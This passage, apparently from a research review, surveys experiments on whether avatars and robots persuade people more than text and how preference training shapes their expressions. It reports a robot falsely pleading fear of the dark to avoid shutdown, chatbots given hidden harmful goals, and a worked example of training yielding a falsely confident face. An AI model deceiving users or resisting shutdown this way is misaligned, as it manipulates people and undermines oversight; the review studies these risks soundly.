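In *Future You*, Albrecht, Yin and colleagues (2025) had people talk for about seven minutes with an AI version of themselves several decades older. Some typed to it, some heard it speak, and some saw a photorealistic, aged version of their own face whose movements matched its speech. A control group talked with a neutral voice chatbot. The study had 92 participants.

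All three versions of the future self made people feel more connected to their own future than the control did, and none was significantly better than the others. The avatar produced the largest gain in how vividly people imagined their future selves (1.08, versus 0.88 for voice and 0.86 for text), but the difference was not significant. People found the three formats similarly trustworthy and persuasive. Those who rated their conversation as more persuasive tended to change more, whatever the format, though they may have rated it highly because they had changed.

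With about 23 people per group, the experiment had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was large, roughly 0.8 standard deviations or more. It would have missed an advantage as small as the one Wittenberg and colleagues found. The format seemed to affect what people talked about. People in the text conversations talked mostly about careers, while those who heard or saw their future selves reflected more on life in general.

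A larger experiment from October 2026 is the best evidence that avatars can be more persuasive than text. In *Whale You Go Green?*, Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026) randomly assigned 576 Americans to a text chatbot, one of four avatars that spoke with them in real time, or no conversation. The avatars were a beluga whale, the activist Greta Thunberg, the actress Emma Watson and an unnamed woman. Before and after the conversation, people chose one product from each of four same-price pairs, such as two shampoos, one with less packaging.

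The fairest comparison is between the unnamed woman and the text chatbot, because both had a neutral character, similar instructions and the same facts about packaging. On average, people who talked with the woman chose the lower-packaging product 0.4 more times out of four, or about two extra choices for every five people. The chatbot had no effect compared with no conversation. Choices did not differ significantly between the four avatars, so a famous face gave no clear advantage.

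The unnamed woman, however, did not improve general attitudes to the environment significantly more than the chatbot did, and no avatar increased willingness to donate or share climate information. Two months later, after some people had talked with their agent a second time, only the whale group still chose significantly more low-packaging products than the control group.

The effect on choices is hard to attribute to the face. The avatars were stylised images, and they also had voices, which the chatbot lacked. People may have discussed more in five minutes of speaking than in five minutes of typing. They rated the female avatar no more credible than the chatbot, with both averaging 4.69 out of 7. The chatbot was a weak comparison because it mostly invited people to reflect, whereas the models in Hackenburg's experiments argued hard for a position. The avatars might not be more persuasive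 than a text system that makes 37 claims in a conversation.

Still, the pattern is worth taking seriously, because attitudes and actions can respond to different things. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), the AI conversations that changed attitudes most were not the ones that led the most people to act. Information drove the change in attitudes but not the change in behaviour. If a face or voice mainly affects what people do, studies of opinion would not detect the effect. The product task is only modest evidence for this, because nobody bought anything and donations did not change.

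Separating the effect of the face from that of the voice requires comparing a spoken agent with the same agent plus a face. Of these experiments, only *Future You* did that, and *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (November 2026) said researchers still needed to test the effect of adding a visible body to voice. A spoken AI can persuade people without a face. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), a spoken AI moved people's beliefs more than a control conversation did, but only 24 people took part in that version and they could also read a transcript.

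### Avatars against human speakers

If an avatar persuades as well as a person on video, its face at least does no harm. Benadof, Cabezas and Schwartz (2026), in *Effectiveness of Humanized AI Avatars and Messenger Gender for Dental Postprocedure Instructions*, tested this in December 2023. They asked 650 Americans to imagine having dental implant surgery and showed them a video of aftercare instructions. The speaker was a real woman, a nearly photorealistic avatar or a cartoonish one. Some people who saw an avatar learned beforehand that AI had generated the video. The average answers, on a scale from 1 to 7, were:

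| Speaker | Likely to follow the instructions | Likely to return to the dentist |
|---|---|---|
| Real person | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Realistic avatar | 6.5 | 6.3 |
| Cartoonish avatar | 6.3 | 6.0 |
| Realistic avatar, disclosed as AI | 6.4 | 6.2 |
| Cartoonish avatar, disclosed as AI | 6.4 | 6.2 |

The realistic avatar did as well as the real person, while the undisclosed cartoon did significantly worse on both questions. Everyone understood the instructions about equally well. A second experiment, with 256 people, compared a male and a female avatar. Women said they were somewhat more likely to follow the instructions when the avatar was male (6.7 compared with 6.4, p = 0.05), while men showed no clear preference. An avatar's apparent gender may therefore matter as much as whether the speaker is an avatar or a real person.

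In a Chinese experiment, an avatar was less persuasive than the man it was made from. Wang, Wu and Ni (2026), in *The detachment of responsibility*, showed 211 people a video recommending screening for pancreatic cancer. The video used either a real recording of the man or his avatar, and the speaker was presented as either a cancer doctor or a video blogger. Intention to get screened averaged 5.80 out of 7 with the man and 5.44 with the avatar, a moderate difference.

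People also held the avatar less responsible for the accuracy and consequences of the advice, especially when it appeared as a doctor, and this difference statistically accounted for the gap in intention. The researchers had told everyone that the human wrote the message. A viewer might reasonably feel that a doctor who appears in person risks their reputation in a way that a generated copy does not.

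Sartore and Signori, in *Splitting Source Evaluation and Compliance*, found no such gap. They advised 338 women aged 40 to 80 to have either a mammogram or psychotherapy. The advice was the same whether it came from a human professional or a realistic avatar labelled as AI. The women trusted the avatar less (5.08 out of 7, compared with 5.73 for the human) and thought it slightly less accurate, but their intention to follow the advice was almost the same (4.82 with the avatar and 4.72 with the human). Given the spread of the answers, any advantage for the human was probably smaller than in the cancer study.

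### Does it help to disclose that the speaker is AI?

Sartore and Signori suggest that their results differ from those of Wang and colleagues because they disclosed the AI fully and earlier researchers did not. This explanation doesn't work because the avatar videos in the cancer study carried a notice that AI had generated them, as Chinese rules require, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed to identify the speaker correctly. The human videos had no notice, so we can't tell whether people were responding to the avatar or to the label. The two studies also differed in country, participants' ages and medical topic.

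The dental experiment is more informative because it varied disclosure separately. Benadof and colleagues report that disclosure made people less willing to return to the dentist, but they compared the disclosed avatars with the real person. When each avatar is compared with its own unlabelled version, disclosure lowered willingness to return by about 0.16 points for the realistic avatar and raised it by about 0.19 for the cartoon. A rough calculation from the published error estimates suggests that neither change was statistically significant. The label did make the realistic video less engaging.

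Hackenburg and colleagues likewise note that labelling messages as AI-generated has not been found to make them less persuasive. Disclosure may make people trust an AI speaker somewhat less, but there is little sign so far that it changes what they intend to do. This is good news for a hospital that wants to be honest about its avatar. It also means that a label is weak protection against manipulation, because a customer can know that a face is artificial without knowing why it looks worried or who profits if they respond.

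### People can like an agent more and follow it less

Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* (2025) describes four experiments by the psychologist Sidney Scott-Sharoni on how humanlike agents influence people. In the first, people answered trivia questions, saw an AI's answer and could change their own. The more humanlike they rated the agent, the less often they changed their answers to match it. In the second, a voice agent advised people on moral judgements, such as what to do when a restaurant undercharges. They liked the humanlike agent better but followed the robotic one's advice more.

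In the third experiment, a prisoner's dilemma, people cooperated less over time with a humanlike agent, while their cooperation with a robotic one stayed steady. In the last experiment, a simulated drive in an autonomous car, people did not consistently obey either kind of agent.

Scott-Sharoni attributes the pattern to automation bias, the tendency to regard machines as more objective than people. This makes sense for trivia, where friendliness doesn't indicate knowledge. The experiments concerned humanlike agents in general, and the published summary mentions no faces, so they are indirect evidence about avatars. They do show that an operator can't assume a more likeable agent will persuade people more often.

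### Why a face might not help

One drawback of giving a model a face is slower delivery. At an ordinary speaking pace, an avatar would need about two minutes to say the 294 words that a text model sends at once. If the number of claims drives persuasion, speaking them aloud reduces the model's advantage, although speech is still much faster than the debaters' typing.

A face can also compete with the message for attention. In *A Feasibility Study on Usability and Trust among Population Groups* (2025), people judged a medical avatar that also displayed its answers as text. The text contributed most to their trust, perhaps because the sound was not always clear, and the avatar's hospital uniform contributed least. *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (2026) suggests that a face or a pair of eyes may also make people feel less anonymous, and so less willing to confide in the agent or accept its guidance.

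Under the uncanny valley hypothesis, which the roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed in 1970, people warm to an artificial figure as it becomes more humanlike, but find it eerie when it is almost human. *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026) reports that earlier research found this reaction to be weaker with text and voice agents, which would give them an advantage over avatars. Albrecht and colleagues cite a study in which people found avatars with their own face more uncanny than ones with a stranger's face, which might limit the value of blending a user's features into an avatar.

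But eeriness explains the results on persuasion poorly. In the dental experiment the realistic avatar did well and the cartoon did badly, the reverse of what a simple version of the hypothesis predicts. Sartore and Signori report that women found their avatar eerier than the human and were just as willing to follow its advice. (The average scores they print are higher for the human, so the scale was probably reversed.)

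Finally, a face may add little because there is little room for improvement. People in the dental experiment rated the real speaker 6.5 out of 7, so even a better speaker could hardly have scored higher. Similarly, if an argument is strong enough to convince most of the people who could be convinced, a warm expression adds little. If this explanation is right, a face should matter more when the arguments are weak or the listener is tired, which the elaboration likelihood model also predicts.

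### What these tests could miss

None of these experiments tested an agent like Emma. The dental avatars, which date from 2023, and the cancer avatar delivered fixed scripts. They could not detect a frown or learn which expression worked on a particular viewer. The avatars in the packaging experiment held conversations, but the researchers did not vary how the avatars' faces behaved.

Most of the experiments also lasted a single short session, but trust in a companion or coach, or irritation with its habits, may build over months. The packaging experiment followed people for two months, but half of them dropped out.

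The agents' goals matter more for manipulation. These goals were for people to recover from surgery, have a cancer checked, think about their future or use less packaging. Most people already share these aims, so they had little reason to resist, and persuading them didn't require misleading them. When Sabour and colleagues gave text chatbots a hidden harmful goal, many more people made bad choices than with a helpful chatbot. A face could make such an agent more effective by making it seem kind, or less effective by making people wary. We can't learn which from studies that compare formats using benign goals.

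A face could also increase an agent's influence without making any single conversation more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the number of people a message reaches can matter more for large-scale persuasion than how well it works on each of them. Their participants talked for a median of 14 minutes because the researchers paid them. Outside an experiment, people have to want to start a conversation and stay in it. Emma had more than a million conversations in its first two weeks, which suggests that a lifelike face can draw people in.

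## Do physical robots influence people more than screens do?

A social robot can stand beside someone while asking them for something, which an avatar on a screen cannot do. Researchers have tested whether this matters by comparing people's responses to the same robot in the room and on video.

In an experiment that Wilma Bainbridge and colleagues published in 2011, a humanoid robot directed people through simple tasks with books. Some people were in the room with the robot, and others saw it over a live video link. Both groups readily greeted it and cooperated with it, but those in the room were more likely to comply when it directed them to throw textbooks into a rubbish bin. They also kept a greater distance from it. The odd request tests the robot's influence better than an ordinary one because people had an obvious reason to refuse. But they knew they were in an experiment and may have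 assumed that the researchers didn't mind losing the books.

Jamy Li reviewed 33 experiments on this question in a 2015 survey. Robots were generally more persuasive, and made a better impression, when physically present than on a screen. People responded to a robot on a screen in much the same way as to a virtual character, so being in the room seems to matter more than having a mechanical body. Li counted how many results favored each side but did not average the sizes of the effects, so the survey doesn't show how large the advantage is.

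The evidence from other reviews is less clear. A 2022 systematic review covered 60 studies of persuasive robots, from papers available up to August 2019. Social robots generally had more influence than leaflets, phones or machines without social features, but results were mixed when they were compared with virtual agents or human persuaders.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to a Credible and Socially Present Robot* (Xu, Chen and You, 2023) found only two experiments that compared trust in a physical robot with trust in a virtual one. The first, with 24 people, found more trust in the physical robot, but the estimate was very imprecise (a correlation of 0.34, with a 95% interval from −0.08 to 0.65). The second, with 75 people, found no significant difference. Across all the experiments in the review, humanlike cues had more effect on trust when the robot was physically present, but those experiments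 may have differed in other ways too.

People may comply with a robot in the room because it is harder to ignore, or because refusing it feels awkward, as refusing a stranger does. The virtual agents in these comparisons were much cruder than Emma, so physical robots could have a smaller advantage over current avatars.

### Bodily and vocal cues

In 2012 Vijay Chidambaram, Yueh-Hsuan Chiang and Bilge Mutlu tested which of a robot's cues make it persuasive. They asked 32 people to rank objects by how useful they would be for surviving in a desert, and a humanoid robot suggested changes to the ranking. The robot used bodily cues (such as gaze and gestures), an expressive voice, both, or neither. People followed its suggestions more often when it used nonverbal cues, and the bodily cues had more effect than the vocal ones.

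The experiment measured compliance directly, which many studies of robots do not. But few people know what to take into a desert, so participants had little reason to resist the robot's advice. The 2022 review found that people take a robot's advice more often when a task is difficult. The robot without cues may also have seemed broken or less capable, which would make it a poor comparison, just as a person who sits still is a poor comparison for one who mimics. The experiment had only 32 participants and four versions of the robot, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

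### Cues that made people distrust a robot

In another 2012 experiment, the psychologist David DeSteno, the roboticist Cynthia Breazeal and their colleagues first looked for cues that reveal how people will behave. They had 86 students talk in pairs for five minutes, either face to face or by text chat. Each student then received four tokens, worth $1 each if kept and $2 each to the partner if given away. A pair earned the most if both students gave away all their tokens, but each student earned more by keeping them.

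The students also guessed how many tokens their partner would give them. Those who had talked face to face guessed about 37% more accurately than the others, although both groups were equally generous. Something in their partner's appearance, movements or voice evidently helped them guess.

The researchers coded 12 behaviours in the recordings and looked for a combination that predicted selfish play. They settled on face touching, hand touching, crossing the arms and leaning away. None of these predicted much alone, but students who did them more often gave and received fewer tokens. The researchers chose this set partly based on how the cues correlated with the tokens, so it could have reflected chance patterns in a few dozen students.

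They therefore tested the set of four cues with Nexi, a humanoid robot whose gestures they could control exactly. Sixty-four people from the Boston area each talked with Nexi for ten minutes. Two hidden operators controlled it, and the one who spoke for it did not know which gestures it was making. Nexi performed each cue one to three times with 31 of the participants and made ordinary conversational gestures with the other 33.

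People who saw the four cues rated Nexi about 0.7 points less trustworthy on a seven-point scale. Those who trusted Nexi less expected fewer tokens from it and gave it fewer. The cues did not change how much people liked the robot, so they seem to have affected what people expected it to do, as the expressions in de Melo's bargaining games did.

The effect on how many tokens people gave is less certain. In the researchers' statistical model, the cues affected giving only through the trust ratings. Multiplying the published estimates along that path gives a small correlation, roughly 0.09, between the cues and the number of tokens given.

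These cues can be useful evidence about a stranger. Robert Frank, an economist who worked on the study, has argued that signals of trustworthiness must be hard to produce or somewhat unreliable, because otherwise selfish people would all have learned to fake them. But a robot's designer can easily leave out the crossed arms. An operator who planned to exploit customers would do so, and a missing warning would be even harder for customers to notice than a false smile.

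### Gaze, gestures and pointing

*Combining Robotic Persuasive Strategies* (Ham, Cuijpers and Cabibihan, 2015) describes an experiment in which a robot called Nao told the fable of the boy who cried wolf. The researchers copied its movements from a professional actor, including a running motion and hands cupped around the mouth for a shout. People listened in pairs. The robot either looked at each of them in turn or stared at a point between them, and it either gestured or kept its arms still. Listeners then rated the lying boy from −3 to 3, and the researchers took a lower rating as a sign that the story was more persuasive.

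| Robot's behaviour | Average rating of the lying boy |
|---|---|
| Neither gaze nor gestures | 0.27 |
| Gaze only | 0.45 |
| Gestures only | 0.95 |
| Gaze and gestures | 0.07 |

The researchers analysed data from 48 people after excluding 16 who had misjudged whether the robot was looking at them. The pattern was the same when they included those 16.

Ham and colleagues conclude that gaze makes a robot more persuasive, because listeners the robot looked at rated the boy lower on average than those it didn't (0.26 compared with 0.61, p = 0.03). But the four separate averages suggest that gaze helped only when the robot also gestured. The largest difference came from the robot that gestured without looking at anyone, which was less persuasive than the others. The robot that used both cues was not significantly more persuasive than the one that used neither.

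Gestures without eye contact may have seemed meant for someone else. Adding cues does not always add influence. Neither gaze nor gestures changed how people rated the robot, so a questionnaire about the robot would have missed the effect on how they responded to the story. But on average, no group condemned the boy, and nobody tested whether the listeners told fewer lies.

Gaze can also affect how people make a decision. In 2021 Marwen Belkaid and colleagues had people play the game of chicken against iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot. In this game, two drivers head towards each other. Each does best by driving on while the other swerves, but both do worst if neither swerves. Before the player chose, iCub looked either at them or away.

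People took longer to choose when iCub looked at them. A model of their response times suggested that they needed more evidence before deciding, and the researchers also found differences in brain activity. People who mostly saw iCub look away were more likely to adopt a strategy focused on their own results. The robot's gaze affected their thinking, but slower decisions aren't necessarily worse, and a look that makes a shopper pause before buying could even protect them.

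A robot's gaze may also create moral pressure. Xu and colleagues describe a short 2014 report in which a robot that made eye contact was better at getting people to donate than one that did not, and people said they felt more moral pressure. If the charity was good, the gaze may have reminded them of a reason to give that they already accepted. The same pressure would be harder to defend if the robot were selling an extended warranty.

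Pointing directs attention more explicitly than gaze. In *Humans vs. Robots* (Merwin, Hammack and colleagues, 2026), 106 students watched videos in which a hand pointed at one of two boxes and, after a three-second wait, a toy appeared from one of them. Each student saw either a human hand, a five-fingered robot hand or a three-fingered gripper. The hand pointed at the correct box only half the time, so pointing gave no useful information about where to look.

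During the wait, students who had seen the human hand looked at the indicated box for 496 milliseconds and the other box for 338. With the humanlike robot hand, the figures were 359 and 209. With the gripper, they were 435 and 359, which was not a significant difference. Merwin and colleagues conclude that people used pointing by the human and humanlike hands but not by the gripper.

That conclusion depends on the comparison used. Students also looked at a box longer after a hand had pointed at it than after the hand had pointed straight down, by an average of about 271 milliseconds for the human hand, 116 for the humanlike robot hand and 145 for the gripper. By this measure, the gripper looks no less effective than the humanlike hand. The gripper also had to point with its whole body, so its gesture was different.

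The finding about trust is clearer. Students' trust ratings did not predict how much they used the pointing. They trusted a hand more when it seemed intelligent and likeable, but their eyes could follow a hand whether or not they trusted it. So a customer who distrusts the sales robot might still follow its glance to the more expensive vacuum cleaner. The videos tested only where people looked, and nobody chose or bought anything.

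### What the meta-analyses found

Xu and colleagues pooled experiments like these in two meta-analyses. One covered social presence and the other covered trust. They compared more humanlike or natural cues with more machinelike ones and expressed each difference as a correlation. Some papers had reported a result only as "non-significant", so the researchers calculated each average twice, once counting those results as zero and once leaving them out. Counting them as zero gives:

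| Outcome and type of cue | Effects | People | Average weighted by study size | Unweighted average (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social presence, all cues | 25 | 2,498 | 0.17 | 0.27 (0.16 to 0.38) |
| Social presence, movement | 4 | 230 | 0.24 | 0.33 (−0.07 to 0.64) |
| Social presence, face and gaze | 1 | 24 | 0.69 | 0.69 (0.40 to 0.86) |
| Trust, all cues | 44 | 4,147 | 0.14 | 0.14 (0.08 to 0.19) |
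| Trust, movement | 8 | 567 | 0.20 | 0.14 (−0.004 to 0.27) |
| Trust, face and gaze | 6 | 473 | 0.17 | 0.20 (0.04 to 0.35) |

Xu and colleagues describe the effects of facial and movement cues as medium to large. The only large effect comes from a single experiment with 24 people, which compared a collaborative robot arm that seemed to look at things with one that did not. Three of the four results for movement and social presence come from the same paper. Leaving out the unreported null results raises the weighted averages for trust to 0.28 for faces and 0.31 for movement, which is about medium at best. Humanlike language had a similar effect on trust, at 0.22.

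The category of facial cues is also a mixture that includes a smile on a virtual agent, a robot's gaze, and a comparison between having a face and having none. A designer therefore can't use the averages to judge whether smiling more would help. The smile itself had a small, non-significant effect on trust. The averages also combine physical robots with agents that existed only on screens.

Unpublished null results could also inflate the published average. Xu and colleagues checked for publication bias with a fail-safe number, the number of missing null studies needed to make the overall result non-significant, and found none. They calculated 4,066, far above the threshold of 355. The standard formula gives that threshold for all 69 effects together, so the test appears to have combined social presence and trust. A high fail-safe number makes it unlikely that the true average is zero, but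 it doesn't rule out a much smaller average than the published one.

The trust analysis also excluded five articles because they measured trust through behaviour, such as how people allocated resources. It therefore estimates how much cues change what people say about a robot. Hale's work with virtual characters had already shown that such statements can be poor predictors of whether people hand over money.

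### When people push back

A robot that tries too obviously to influence people can provoke reactance, in which they push back against the pressure they feel. They may become angry, think of objections or do the opposite of what the robot advises. Aimi Ghazali, Jaap Ham and colleagues have run several experiments on what makes reactance more or less likely.

In a 2018 study, people received advice from an artificial agent that was not a robot, a robot that spoke and blinked, or a robot that also moved its head, changed its expression and varied its tone. The most expressive robot provoked the most reactance, especially in people who felt involved in the task. People who care about a decision may resent a robot that seems to be trying hard to change it.

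The robot's expression also matters. In another 2018 experiment, 72 people played a game with advice from a robot whose eyebrows and lips turned either up or down. The upturned face was more persuasive, earned more trust and provoked less reactance. The difference in trust corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44, larger than most in the trust analysis by Xu and colleagues. Liking for the robot statistically accounted for the effects on trust and reactance. The robot's expression was no evidence of how good its advice was, so people who followed the advice because of the robot's face gave the face too much weight.

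In a 2019 experiment by the same group, one robot moved its head and gave praise at random, another copied the person's head movements, and a third copied them and also timed its praise to fit what the person did. People liked the third robot most and showed the least reactance to it, but they did not comply with it more often. Similarly, people sometimes liked avatars more when the avatars mimicked them, but their behaviour stayed the same.

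The experiments don't show that more expressive robots consistently meet more resistance. An expression that fits the situation may reduce the feeling of pressure, while an obvious effort to persuade increases it. Reactance also offers limited protection against manipulation, because people can resist only if they feel pressured. For example, a customer might resent a robot's hurt look but not notice it glancing at a particular shelf.

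People don't always resist pressure, even when it is obvious. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment by Aike Horstmann and colleagues in which a Nao robot sometimes objected aloud when people were about to switch it off, falsely claiming to be afraid of the dark. Of the 43 people who heard the objection, 13 left the robot on. This resembles the sad face shown to a customer who tries to cancel, but the robot used words, and nobody has shown that a facial expression alone would be enough to change what people do.

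### Children

The evidence on trust does not establish that children are especially easy for an expressive robot to influence. In *A Meta-analysis on Children's Trust in Social Robots*, Stower, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2021) reviewed 20 studies, separating social trust, such as believing that a robot will keep a secret, from trust in its competence. They compared more humanlike conditions with more machinelike ones. The humanlike conditions included real people in some studies and robots that made mistakes in others.

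Humanlike features had no clear effect on social trust, with an average of 0.18 standard deviations (95% interval −0.02 to 0.38). For trust in competence, the average was 0.17 (−0.07 to 0.41) when the researchers analysed it alone, but −0.26 (−0.45 to −0.07) when they analysed both kinds of trust together. Because the direction of this estimate depends on the statistical model, it is weak evidence for either an increase or a decrease. Children liked the humanlike versions less, by 0.54 standard deviations (0.09 to 1.00), although the researchers had not searched systematically for studies of liking.

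The individual studies also disagree. Stower and colleagues cite one in which children rated an emotionally expressive robot lower on social trust than an unexpressive one. In another, 17 children aged three to five trusted a robot that responded to them at the right moments more than one that did not. Good timing may matter more to a young child than a wide range of expressions.

Most of these studies were too small to settle the question. Those that compared separate groups on social trust had 34 children on average, and an 11% chance of detecting an effect of the size the meta-analysis found. A study would need about 490 children in each group to have an 80% chance. Plots of the results were also somewhat lopsided, which can happen when small studies with null results go unpublished.

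A 2018 experiment on conformity gives stronger reason for concern. Anna-Lisa Vollmer and colleagues adapted Solomon Asch's test, in which people judge the length of lines after hearing others give an obviously wrong answer. Children aged seven to nine answered either alone or after three small humanoid robots. Their accuracy fell from 87% alone to 75% with the robots, and 74% of their wrong answers matched the robots' answers. Adults conformed to a group of people but not to the robots.

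The robots gave no arguments, and the children could see the lines for themselves. The robots influenced the children by answering aloud as a group, so the result provides little evidence about smiles or gaze. It does suggest that what children say about trusting a robot may poorly predict how they behave beside several robots.

Adults can also conform to robots. The 2022 review describes three experiments based on Asch's. The earliest found no significant pressure from robots, but the two later ones did, after researchers made the robots act in unison or mixed them with human peers. Shoppers may therefore feel more pressure when several robots and a salesperson all recommend the same product than when a single robot does.

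### Hidden operators and first meetings

In most of this research, a person secretly controlled the robot, which researchers call the Wizard of Oz method. In the 2022 review, 87% of the studies took place in a laboratory, mostly with a hidden operator, and the same was true of 13 of the 20 studies of children's trust. The method lets researchers test behaviour that robots can't yet produce, and DeSteno's team used it carefully by keeping the speaker unaware of the gestures. But a human operator understands what people say and knows when to pause, so an autonomous robot of the time would have made more mistakes and probably had less influence. Full-duplex models may now supply some of the timing that once required an operator.

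Most participants were also meeting the robot for the first time. A typical session lasted between 30 minutes and two hours, and the 2022 review found only two field studies of long-term persuasion, one lasting six weeks and the other six months. People look closely at a new machine, so a robot's gestures may have less effect once people are used to them. But trust could grow with use, which would make a household robot more influential than one in a laboratory.

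Questionnaires can miss influence as well as exaggerate it. Merwin and colleagues describe an experiment, published by Paul Robinette and colleagues in 2016, in which a robot guided people through a building, sometimes badly, before a simulated fire. All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot when the alarm sounded, although half had just watched it lose its way. A survey of their trust would not have predicted this, because people could recognise the robot as a poor guide and still follow it. They may have thought that an emergency robot knew something they didn't, or had no time to think.

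## How do AI systems learn which expressions to show, and could they learn manipulative ones?

In most experiments on avatars and robots, researchers chose each cue in advance or a hidden operator triggered it. A commercial agent has to pick its own smiles and glances, and its choices depend on how its developers built it. Developers first wrote rules, later had models imitate recordings of people, and now also train models to produce the expressions that raters prefer.

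### From rules to imitation

Early facial robots switched between preset expressions, which engineers tuned by hand using the Facial Action Coding System, and followed scripts for moving their eyes and heads. Behavior produced this way looks mechanical, but an investigator can read the rules behind it. If a rule-based robot looked sad whenever a customer tried to cancel, someone must have written a rule that made it do so.

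*Eye, Robot* (Hu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared rules with imitation as ways to control the gaze of a humanoid robot head. One set of rules moved only the eyes, another only the head, and a third moved both, with the eyes leading. The imitation model learned from webcam recordings of a person's eye and head movements. It predicts the next twentieth of a second of movement from the previous second and the direction the eyes should point. Its typical error over two-second clips was a little under one degree per joint, compared with nearly eight degrees for the best rules. The test clips showed the same person as the training clips, which favoured the model. Nobody rated the robot's gaze, so we don't know whether people find it natural or trust it more. Hu and colleagues say that unwarranted trust needs study before wider use.

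In a separate part of the system, a general-purpose AI model decides where the robot looks, based on a camera image and a written instruction, for example to notice a man in a white shirt. Without further training, an operator could therefore use one sentence to direct a sales robot's glance to the more expensive vacuum cleaner, and the imitation model would make the glance look human.

Pure imitation does not reward a model for its effect on anyone. If the people in the recordings mostly nodded when they understood, the model will nod at similar moments. But recordings of conversation, including the kind used to build Emma, do not show what the listener was thinking, so the model can nod even when the rest of the system has not interpreted the sentence correctly.

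*Avatar Forcing* (Ki, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that listeners in the available recordings moved their faces much less than speakers did and often held a stiff posture. Models trained to imitate these recordings become stiff too, which is one reason developers have turned to preference training.

### Training a listening face on people's ratings

The clearest account of preference training for faces is *Facial Expression Generation Aligned with Human Preference for Natural Dyadic Interaction* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, March 2026). The researchers object that training by imitation treats every recording as equally correct, even those in which the listener was inattentive. Their method starts with imitation and then corrects it with human ratings.

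The model takes in video of a speaker and the words spoken. Two image networks process each frame. One captures fine details of the face and head, and the other captures the frame's overall emotional meaning. A language model with seven billion parameters combines their output with the words and produces a series of values for the listener's expression and head pose. The researchers divide the range of each value into 256 steps, so the language model can generate a face much as it generates text. Software turns the values into a moving three-dimensional head. In the first stage of training, the model learns to reproduce what the real listener did.

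In the second stage, the model proposes four different responses to each clip. Raters watch these and the recorded human response alongside the speaker, and score all five for empathy, appropriateness, engagement and naturalness. The score for each response is

*r* = *α*₁ × empathy + *α*₂ × appropriateness + *α*₃ × engagement + *α*₄ × naturalness,

where the weights *α*₁ to *α*₄ lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.

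Training then uses only the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses. The technique, direct preference optimisation, compares the model with a frozen copy of itself from the end of the imitation stage. Write π for the probability that the current model gives a response to the speaker's clip, and π₀ for the probability under the frozen copy. The model learns by reducing

−log σ( *β* [ log(π(best) / π₀(best)) − log(π(worst) / π₀(worst)) ] ),

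where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and *β* controls how closely the model stays to the frozen copy. This quantity falls when the best response becomes more likely than it was and the worst becomes less likely. The size of the gap in scores makes no difference, so a narrow win counts as much as a clear one.

Twenty-five students and graduates then rated the results from 1 to 5:

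| Quality | Imitation only | With preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriateness | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| Empathy | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| Engagement | 3.7 | 4.2 |
| Naturalness | 3.3 | 4.5 |

These are large gains, though the participants judged the same four qualities that the training had rewarded. On the larger of two datasets, preference training also made the faces less like those of the real listeners, raising the average squared error by about 18%. But the faces' estimated emotional tone came slightly closer to the real listeners', so the training did more than exaggerate the expressions.

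None of the four terms measures whether an expression is honest or serves the user. A high empathy score means that the face looked empathetic to a rater. The raters could not have checked for honesty, because a video of a face doesn't show what the system knows or whose interests it serves. They were also onlookers, and nobody asked the speakers how the faces affected them.

### Two faces for one piece of advice

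An invented example shows how this could go wrong. Suppose a developer uses the same scores to train the face that an avatar shows while giving advice. A customer asks which of two insurance policies to buy, and the system is unsure. It could look warm and eager, or it could look hesitant, which would match its doubt. With equal weights, raters' scores might come out like this:

| Face | Empathy | Appropriateness | Engagement | Naturalness | Mean |
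|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm and eager | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Hesitant | 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3.75 |

If these are the best and worst responses in the group, training makes the eager face more likely and the hesitant one less likely. After many similar comparisons, the avatar would tend to look eager even when its advice is little better than a guess. The customer could reasonably take that look for confidence and skip a second opinion.

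Different weights would rarely change the outcome, because the hesitant face wins only if naturalness counts for more than twice as much as empathy and engagement combined. The raters' knowledge matters more. If they knew that the advice was shaky and gave the eager face 1 for appropriateness, its mean score would fall to 3.75, the same as the hesitant face's.

The raters in this example stand in for future customers, so training has selected the face for its effect on people, and the face gives a false impression of something the customer relies on. This comes close to the working definition of nonverbal manipulation, even though nobody wanted to mislead the customer. It would meet the definition if the face were likely to change which policy people bought.

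### What counts as a better face

Developers can also train an avatar on preferences without asking people to rate its expressions. For each clip, Ki and colleagues treat the recorded human reaction as the better response. The worse response comes from a model that hears only the avatar's own speech and so cannot react to the user. Training on these pairs teaches the avatar to be expressive and responsive, for example by smiling when the user smiles, without any rater having to decide whether the smile is warranted. The researchers present returned smiles as a way to make conversations more engaging, and people preferred the avatar to its strongest rival more than 80% of the time.

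Human ratings are slow to collect, so another approach is to train a model to predict them. In *FMReward*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 65,574 pairs of facial animations, each pair set to the same speech, and asked trained annotators to choose the better animation in each pair. They used these choices to train a reward model that gives each animation a score *s*. The predicted probability that people prefer animation *i* to animation *j* is σ(*sᵢ* − *sⱼ*), where σ is the logistic function. For example, an animation that scores one point higher than another has a predicted 73% chance of being preferred.

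The model agreed with the annotators on 94.0% of pairs held out from training, and a version without the speech input agreed on 93.8%. The full model therefore relied almost entirely on how the face moved, probably because many pairs differed in visible faults such as jitter. A reward model like this could hardly detect whether a smile suits the sentence, let alone whether the sentence is true.

Wu and colleagues then used the scores to adjust an existing animation model, which took about three and a half hours on one graphics card. A small group of viewers mostly preferred the result, although the movement of the upper face matched the recordings slightly less closely than before. A developer with such a reward model can score any number of new expressions without a person looking at them.

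Researchers are applying similar methods to robots. *HAPI* (2025) describes robot facial expressions learned from people's choices between pairs of expressions. In *Generating Natural and Expressive Robot Gestures through Iterative Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a language model writes gestures to accompany speech, and ratings from an online crowd serve as the reward for the next round of training.

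### A face made to persuade

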